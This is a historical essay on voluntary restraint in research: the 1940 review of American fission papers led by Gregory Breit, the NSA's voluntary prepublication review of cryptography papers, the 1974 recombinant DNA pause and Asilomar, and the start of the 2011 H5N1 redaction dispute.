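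Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the main committee, which covered every field of possible military interest. Breit ran the subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview recorded by Weart (1975), he recalled describing its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He picked reviewers he trusted, although none had official clearance, and left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

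When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit mailed it to the other members of the subcommittee, collected their opinions and told the editor the decision. The subcommittee passed some papers as harmless and withheld others, which only a limited number of researchers could then read. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or another form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

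The editors agreed. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating, across all defence-related fields and not just physics. Smyth congratulated American scientists on "their complete cooperation" with an arrangement that no law required. But he did not say how many papers were reviewed, and he said that referrals soon fell almost to zero as physicists moved into war work. The best available count is in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), which describes a list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld and that Tate sent to the printer in March 1946. So few groups were doing the sensitive work that a committee could have covered most of it by stopping only a few dozen papers.

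### From voluntary review to government secrecy

The government took over gradually. In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and made the Uranium Committee part of it. According to Smyth's membership lists, five of the six people on Breit's subcommittee, including Breit, also sat on the reorganised Uranium Committee. One of the five, Briggs, directed a federal bureau, although Weart says that physicists ran the review "with no government participation". Authors still had no legal duty to submit their papers, but many of the people reviewing those papers were also advising the government on uranium.

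The government then began to fund the research. Columbia signed the first contract, for $40,000, in November 1940, and a year later there were sixteen projects. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from self-censorship by individuals to censorship by journals, then to government secrecy under civilians and finally to military secrecy. By February 1942 Bush was writing about security clearances for scientists, in a letter that Wellerstein has made public in *Documents from Restricted Data*. The army took over the bomb programme later that year. Breit's arrangement nominally survived until at least June 1945, but it had done most of its work by the end of 1941. It therefore lasted about a year and a half as a voluntary system, while some of the papers stayed unpublished for five or six years.

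### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

Weart thought withholding the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. German physicists abandoned it for heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, but never obtained enough. Weart argued that the Germans might have stayed with carbon if Fermi and Anderson had published their figure.

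Later work makes this much less certain. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements of neutron absorption in graphite using modern values. Physicists on both sides had calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through the graphite, which also depends on how strongly carbon scatters them. Both used a scattering value about a fifth too low, which made every graphite look more absorbent than it was. The recalculated absorption is 7.7 millibarns (a measure of how likely an atom is to capture a neutron) for the German graphite and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the American samples, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon.

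German graphite was worse than American graphite because it contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. American manufacturers could use exceptionally pure petroleum coke, but Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but some of the boron escaped during the burning, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany made a rational choice given the materials it had.

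The American figure could still have helped German physicists by showing that carbon itself was suitable and that something in their graphite was to blame. Wilhelm Hanle measured the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. With both results, the Germans might have looked harder for purer graphite, but they would still have had to produce it by the tonne in wartime. Withholding the figure probably deprived them of a useful clue, but it is hard to believe that it prevented them from building a reactor.

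Secrecy also kept the clue about carbon from friendly scientists. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

Turner's paper is harder to judge. McMillan and Abelson had already published the first step towards plutonium, and Smyth mentions a British letter that suggested investigating plutonium in December 1940, seven months after Turner wrote to Szilard, so the idea was probably within reach of any good group. Katja Grace concludes in her study of Szilard that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises her study. The scale of the American effort supports her conclusion.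 Ord calculates that it employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and Germany never committed anything comparable.

### What Flerov read in the silence

Secrecy may have helped alert the Soviet Union. The physicist Georgy Flerov had reason to watch American journals, since he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published a letter in the *Physical Review* in 1940 reporting that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The science bookseller Ptak describes the letter as being of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but invisible once it was in print. Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to tell him so. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead.

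"Crucial" is probably too strong, because by Ord's account the Soviet Union had had an official nuclear programme since 1939, which it put aside when Germany invaded in 1941, and its spies later had dramatic success inside the British and American projects. Flerov's inference was still sound, and anyone with access to a library could have made it. According to Time, the National Academy publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals, and the *Physical Review* went from two issues a month to one. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that some technical journals had shrunk by as much as half and that nearly three in four physicists were doing military work.

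A committee can hide a particular result much more easily than it can hide a whole field going quiet. Breit's committee had some protection against this problem at first because it let harmless papers through, so fission did not vanish from the journals overnight. That protection ended when the physicists moved into war research and had little harmless work left to publish.

### Why the second attempt held

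War made physicists more willing to withhold results. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". War also reduced the number of people who had to agree. The 1939 plan needed laboratories in four countries, and it failed because of a single refusal in Paris. By June 1940, Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing for their own reasons, so an American physicist who kept quiet was much less likely to lose credit to a European rival.

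The journals were already part of the 1939 plan, since Tate had joined it and Blackett and Cockcroft expected *Nature* to help. But the plan relied on authors to recognise a dangerous result and ask for a delay, and when Joliot chose to publish, *Nature* printed his paper. Breit's system gave the decision to people who could see how separate results fitted together, so it could catch a paper like McMillan and Abelson's, whose authors did not realise it was sensitive. A physicist who disagreed with the committee could in principle have gone to a foreign journal, but with most of Europe at war that was a poor alternative.

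Breit also had better standing than Szilard. He could write to editors as chairman of an Academy subcommittee, with well-known American physicists as his reviewers, whereas the French had only a telegram from two refugees. Szilard's arguments had hardly changed since 1935, and leaving him out may have made them easier to accept.

Protecting credit mattered less than one might expect. The 1939 plan already let authors establish priority by sending papers to journals, but the French still feared losing out because they did not trust other laboratories to follow it. In 1940 physicists had more reason to believe their credit would be protected, and for many it was. The *Physical Review* published two letters on the discovery of plutonium in April 1946, five years after receiving them, and Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951. Szilard's reactor paper, however, came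 out only as a declassified government report.

Even in 1946 nobody was sure who had the right to end the restraint. Tate offered the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop publication. He also consulted Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally required to ask permission, but that a prudent editor would seek advice because of the Espionage Act. Later that year the Atomic Energy Act created a separate legal category for nuclear secrets, "restricted data" (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*).

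## Did voluntary review of cryptography papers by the NSA work?

There is little sign that the National Security Agency's (NSA's) voluntary review of papers on cryptography, the science of codes, ever kept an important result secret for long. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When university researchers began publishing strong codes in the 1970s, it had to persuade them to let it read their papers first, because Congress had passed no law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Researchers had sent the NSA more than 500 papers by January 1988, but hardly anyone was still taking part by 1999. The NSA objected to only a few of the papers it received.

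### The letter, the secrecy orders and the grants

Before the 1970s, the NSA did almost all cryptographic work in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a person's published key to encrypt a message that only that person can read. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon turned the idea into a working system, RSA. It relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. According to a declassified NSA history, government cryptographers had found the same method five years earlier and still regarded it as secret.

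In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium that included several cryptography papers. He warned that publishing such work could violate weapons export rules. Meyer used plain paper and gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* soon found out where he worked. The NSA disowned the letter. Its internal history also treats Meyer as having acted alone, though he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency.

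Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present papers at the symposium. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. The lawyer thought a tenured professor could survive a long court case better than a student, so Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. The government took no action. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid topics the NSA considered sensitive, but its staff would not tell him what they were.

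George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, got a more official warning. In October 1977 the university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office, acting at the NSA's request under the Invention Secrecy Act, forbade him to describe it to anyone but federal agents. The penalty for doing so was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

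The NSA also took an interest in who funded the research. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces the dispute over funding to 1975, when a researcher asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a rule. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected that publishing the results of two proposals, by Adleman and Rivest, could damage national security, and suggested that the two men come to it for funding. Adleman feared that his work would be classified.

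The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. It required Adleman to let it review any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder version. MIT thought the clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### A procedure that bound nobody

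Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter, first wanted a law. His staff drafted a bill creating a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with five-year prison terms for violations. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over civilian technology, and the bill did not advance. The export rules also looked unpromising. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites an internal, nonbinding Justice Department memorandum that concluded that using these rules to restrain publication was unconstitutional.

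Inman had to bargain instead. He visited Berkeley, where by his account he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the danger if Inman was telling the truth about it. In 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that some people worried the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). He also warned that he might go back to Congress if the two sides could not agree.

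The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the NSF. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They rejected compulsory review. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

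Under the procedure recommended in 1981, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would promptly return it with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Both the author and the journal could still ignore the panel.

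In 1940, editors held back a doubtful paper until Gregory Breit's wartime committee had decided on it. Under the NSA scheme, by contrast, the journal reviewed the paper at the same time as the NSA, so an author who took part lost no time and ran no extra risk that a rival would publish first. But the referees would already have copies of a dangerous paper while the NSA was still reading it.

Davida was the only member who voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed compulsory powers. Susan Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that Davida thought spying on poorly protected companies was a greater danger to the country than the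 spread of good codes.

Others shared his doubts. The NSF's advisory committee on mathematics and computing called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, consulted more than 60 experts for the Commerce Department and found them sharply divided over what form any controls should take. Hellman, however, voted for the plan after Inman lobbied him in private. According to the NSA history, he and others had come to accept that their work had some bearing on national security.

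### Who took part, and for how long?

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, by Wallerstein's count, and thought that two of them affected national security. In both cases it reached a settlement that satisfied everyone. Landau counts 35 papers and two requests for changes.

Wallerstein estimated that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and that they published fewer than 100 papers a year. At that rate, they would have published fewer than 150 in the year and a half or so after the study group reported. If all 46 submissions came from that period, authors sent the NSA at least three in ten of their papers, which is a respectable start for a scheme with no penalties but well short of full coverage.

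Participation then grew to at least 80 papers a year after 1982, based on Landau's figure of more than 500 by January 1988. The field was also expanding, so the share of authors taking part may not have risen. The NSA would no longer say exactly how many changes it requested, only that it was "a small number". At least one researcher left a result unpublished at the NSA's request.

In August 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, *New York Times*). At that rate, the NSA would have objected to about 35 of Landau's 500 papers. Most of the objections may have been minor, but 35 is more than either "a small number" or the two early cases would suggest.

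The date the scheme lapsed is harder to establish. A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) reported in 1994 that the study group's "two-year experiment" was still going after fourteen years and had done no lasting harm to research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also described the procedure as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes. But the 1996 history relied on the ACM report, which relied on Landau's article for its account of withheld papers, and Landau was a member of the ACM panel. Neither publication gives the number of submissions in the 1990s.

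Inman recalled to Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the process for a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Banisar wrote in *Stopping Science* (1999) that almost no cryptographers still submitted papers unless they had a relationship with the NSA. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the NSA never withdrew its invitation and authors gradually stopped accepting it. Pierce had already called the scheme a failure in 1984, in an article urging Congress to replace the export rules on cryptography papers with a limited system of prepublication review. That judgement was premature as far as participation was concerned, because researchers submitted many papers over the next four years.

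### An order against work already in public

The NSA gained some goodwill in 1987 by helping to remove a secrecy order that another agency had requested. The order covered work on zero-knowledge proofs of identity by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, who was by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. These proofs let a bank card, for example, prove that it holds a secret number without revealing anything about the number, so a dishonest shopkeeper who recorded the exchange could not imitate the card.

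The three applied for an American patent in July 1986. Because the application mentioned potential military uses, the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. The Army requested a secrecy order, and the Patent Office issued it on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline. The order required the three to warn every American who had seen the work that disclosing it could lead to prison, and to report every foreigner who had seen it.

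Shamir and his co-inventors had already lectured on their invention in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, so Shamir wrote to the organisers for advice. The organisers told colleagues, and several American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA. Within two days the secrecy order was rescinded. The official reason for rescinding it was that the inventors were not Americans.

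The NSA declined to comment at the time, but Shamir publicly thanked its staff for being "extremely helpful behind the scenes", and the NSA's internal history later acknowledged this help. Landau also saw a practical motive, since an agency can follow its competitors more easily if they send it their papers. On that view, the NSA had reason to value the review scheme even if the scheme never suppressed a paper. Researchers who feared losing their right to publish might stop sending manuscripts, and the NSA would then learn of new codes later.

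### How Merkle's paper got out

Two years later, the NSA met open resistance. Merkle, one of the two students who had let Hellman speak for them in 1977, was now at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He had written a paper on encrypting data quickly in software, without the expensive equipment that most systems then needed. The paper also discussed the design of S-boxes, the substitution tables that help scramble the data. The NSA had restricted what people could publish about the S-boxes in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the code the government had adopted in 1977 for civilian use.

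Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking a licence to export a program. Its executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review. Both statements could be sincere if the paper reached the NSA through export licensing rather than the voluntary scheme.

Xerox withheld the paper, but Merkle had already sent it to several colleagues for comment. One of them, unhappy that the NSA had restricted it, gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore posted it to Usenet, a network for sharing messages and programs, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle wrote to those sites to say he disagreed with the posting. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue.

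The author and his employer had gone along with the restriction, but they could not control a reader who had not agreed to it. Their compliance is also hard to interpret. Gilmore said people close to Xerox had told him that the company feared losing business with the intelligence agencies. Xerox's head of research replied that the decision was commercial and had nothing to do with NSA pressure. In both accounts, Xerox withheld the paper for business reasons, not because it agreed that publishing would be dangerous.

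### Trust or low cost?

The scheme may have lasted so long partly because it required almost nothing of authors. They mailed an extra copy to the NSA, their journal did not wait for a reply, and the NSA had no objection more than nine times in ten. MIT had been doing much the same before the study group existed. Much academic work was also of little use to the NSA. In *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, Aaronson discussed a declassified report on a 1992 conference and accepted that academic theorists' progress was of no immediate interest to the agency.

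The other explanation is that the two sides came to trust each other. Hellman's vote supports this, since he had been one of the NSA's most prominent critics and had little to gain by pretending to be convinced. He and Inman later became friends. The ACM panel found that researchers' fears of censorship had eased, and the Israeli case gave researchers reason to believe the NSA would not abuse its position. Trust may also explain why researchers sent in papers when they could have ignored the request without penalty.

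Some cryptographers had other reasons to cooperate, though. Inman had threatened legislation, and from 1982 the NSA gave its own research grants. Hellman was among the first applicants. A cryptographer hoping for a grant might well have wanted to seem helpful.

The two explanations, trust and how little the NSA asked, differ over what researchers would do when asked for a serious sacrifice, and there are very few cases to judge by. One researcher withheld a paper. The two disputes of the early years ended amicably, but nobody reported what the authors gave up. If the scheme had survived many serious requests, that would be good evidence of trust, but it rarely faced any. How little the NSA asked therefore explains more of the record.

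The review may have faded because researchers lost trust in the NSA or because the field grew. The White House severely damaged trust in 1993 when it proposed Clipper, an NSA-designed chip for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would hold the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in, and nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. But Inman blamed the field's growth. A newcomer at a software company had probably never met him and had no particular reason to send papers to the NSA. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) adds that the NSA itself began helping private companies secure their communications in the mid-1990s, so it may have had less reason to discourage the research.

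### Did it stop a blockbuster?

The NSA was never fully satisfied with the arrangement. Wallerstein reports that it worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper so far ahead of the field that it could do serious damage if it got through. Because the journal and the NSA read papers at the same time, a breakthrough might spread among referees before anyone at the NSA understood it. The agency also expected the risk to grow as companies drew more people into the field. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to what the NSA had wanted when they took their cryptographic findings to the government first.

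The major cryptography papers of the period appeared before voluntary review began. Diffie and Hellman published five years earlier, and MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report on RSA after *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The NSA had reviewed the grant application that led to RSA, but it found the wording too general to reveal any threat and returned the application without comment. A finished paper is much easier to assess than a proposal, but the episode suggests that an expert reviewer can easily miss something important before the researchers themselves have found it.

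Inman later concluded that the published codes did less harm than he had feared, because for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted to buy them. When the NSA did hold cryptography back, it did so by influencing products. It pressed IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which gave an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try than a 64-bit key would have. Banisar credits the government's whole campaign, including its export controls, with delaying the widespread use of encryption for more than twenty years. That may be an overestimate, but voluntary review could have contributed very little to the delay, because it left more than nine in ten papers untouched.

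The NSA and IBM kept one important secret for about fifteen years, but the voluntary scheme had nothing to do with it. By 1975 they knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a code by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the results differ, and they designed DES to resist it. The people who knew the method were bound by employment and classification. It stayed secret until Eli Biham and Shamir, who were outside that group, rediscovered it and published it around 1990.

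The unnamed author who gave up a paper at the NSA's request might have had something comparable. If so, other researchers have probably found it by now.

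## Why did biologists' pause on recombinant DNA hold, while the plan to redact bird flu papers collapsed?

Biologists kept to their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA mainly because it covered only a few experiments, lasted seven months, and came from the scientists who most wanted to do those experiments. The plan to redact two bird flu papers lasted less than four months. A US advisory board proposed it in December 2011 and dropped it the following March. Both teams had already finished their experiments and written them up before the board proposed redaction. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to stop the experiments themselves, and that pause lasted a year. The same small field kept to a pause at almost the same time as redaction failed, so how responsible the scientists were can't be the only explanation.

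### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes by growing them in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone the step involving *E. coli*, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

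The pause can't have held just because biologists were unusually obedient, since some molecular biologists of the same generation resisted safety conditions on sharing viruses. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had found hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted to study. He would share them only with people who acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways to force Lewis to hand over the viruses. The NIH eventually backed Lewis and made outside researchers sign a memorandum of understanding, but according to Fredrickson, a number of them did not comply with it.

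Berg's private decision was soon not enough. In 1972 researchers discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to splice together plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. Few people had previously had the skill to make recombinants, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes Berg's later remark that making them "could literally be a high school science experiment". Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists who wrote to ask for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

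Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy put Berg in charge. He gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. The geneticist Norton Zinder reportedly said there that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

### What the letter asked people to stop

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. They asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" a third type, which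 would join animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," the July 1974 letter that called for the pause, admitted that the concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. It asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who stopped work in July knew roughly when the question would come up again.

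Eleven scientists signed the letter calling for the pause, including Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method and were well placed to exploit it. In 1939, by contrast, the request for secrecy had come to the French physicists from two refugees with marginal positions in Columbia's physics department. The signers also controlled some of the materials. A laboratory that needed a plasmid from Cohen had to ask him for it, which gave him a chance to find out what it was for.

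Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. As a result, the pause left out much of the most exciting work. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria, which suggested that bacteria could one day manufacture human hormones. Experiments like Morrow's fell into the third type, so researchers could carry on with them if they thought the risk acceptable.

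### Was the pause "universally observed"?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace says the same. But Grace traces the claim, in the notes, to an article that Berg, who had organised the pause, wrote thirty years later, in 2004. Falkow (2012), in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”*, also says that scientists observed the moratorium, but he was a speaker at the meeting that ended it. Nobody inspected laboratories, and a scientist who secretly broke the moratorium would have left little evidence for historians to find.

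Some better evidence that the pause held comes from two scientists' reactions. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama who had not signed the letter, sent the signers a 16-page response and copied it to hundreds of colleagues. He pledged to stop experiments of the first type, which he was already doing, and argued for tighter restrictions. Watson had signed but soon turned against the whole idea, so he had good reason to point out any cheating he knew of. He recalled being depressed because he couldn't tell whether the delay would last six months or several years.

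Historians who are more critical of the scientists haven't found a breach either. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) documents rivalry over patents and violations of later rules, but no forbidden experiment during the pause. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan) treats the pause as the classic example of a true moratorium. Academic biologists seem to have complied "universally" in the sense that nobody is known to have done the two forbidden types of experiment during those seven months.

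Biologists also had little to gain from breaking the pause. An academic benefits from an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to the colleagues who judged grant applications. Someone who breaks an agreement to keep a result secret gets credit at once, while someone who breaks a pause must first do the work, perhaps for months, and then explain why they did it.

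### The patent filed during the pause

In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. This did not break the agreement, since it required no new experiment, but it meant that two of the people asking others to wait were securing their own claim.

Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, had read about the frog gene experiment in a newspaper and seen its commercial potential, and the deadline for filing was close. According to Yi, Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to be inventors. Two weeks before the Asilomar meeting, Reimers reported on a discussion with Stanford's biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Cohen told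 critics that he would not gain personally from the patent.

Most researchers did not learn of the application until after the meeting, so it probably had little effect on compliance. The effect might have been much larger if they had known, because a scientist who believes that the organisers are using a pause to get ahead has good reason to abandon it. Restraint also hurt some people much more than others. Mertz never did the experiment she had planned, and neither she nor Morrow received legal recognition as an inventor.

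### Asilomar and the vote to resume

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing not to file stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that recommendations would harden into legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics, asked which members of the working group had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience.

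Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made agreement easier by urging researchers to use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Biologists who feared that the meeting would shut down their research could now work on making that research safer, and one group stayed up that night sketching a safer virus for carrying genes.

On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists what legal consequences they might face if somebody got hurt. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Several participants later said the session frightened people into agreeing on their own rules.

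The organisers drafted a statement overnight. They had planned to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner forced one on the proposition that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, opposed the full statement at the end. Cohen later complained that scientists had been afraid to speak their minds, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. If Cohen was right, the consensus was weaker than the vote suggests. But pressure from colleagues was also the only means of enforcing the pause.

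### When the funder took over

The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing, and one of three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

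The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its support from anyone who refused to comply. But Grace quotes a legal analysis which found that the guidelines did not have the status of a regulation and bound institutions only through their funding contracts. Companies without NIH money could ignore them. David Baltimore later said that everyone in industry obeyed anyway, though this too is the recollection of an Asilomar organiser. Companies had reason to comply while Congress was considering bills that would have bound them by law, none of which passed.

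The clearest breach came at UCSF in early 1977, during a race to copy the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan says that Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 1 March, but Yi, citing a university report to the NIH, says that UCSF scientists knew by 4 February and kept working with the copied genes. Ullrich eventually destroyed them and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid. UCSF announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the violation. Some people suspected that the published experiment had not happened as described, because it would have taken only three weeks.

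An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Cook-Deegan lists other cases, including experiments run at Harvard without the required agreement with the NIH and the premature use of recombinant DNA in patients in Israel and Italy.

This does not prove that voluntary restraint works better than rules. The guidelines applied to far more experiments, for much longer, and during a commercial race. They also left records, so historians could find the violations. Still, a biologist could remember the two types of experiment in Berg's letter without consulting anyone, whereas Ullrich's case depended on the difference between "approved" and "certified".

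The rules also changed what people did. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals, and won the race. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new version suggested that those who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

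### The plan to redact the bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Two NIH-funded teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

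The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously against publishing either in full. It recommended that the journals print the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The US health department agreed. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after submission.

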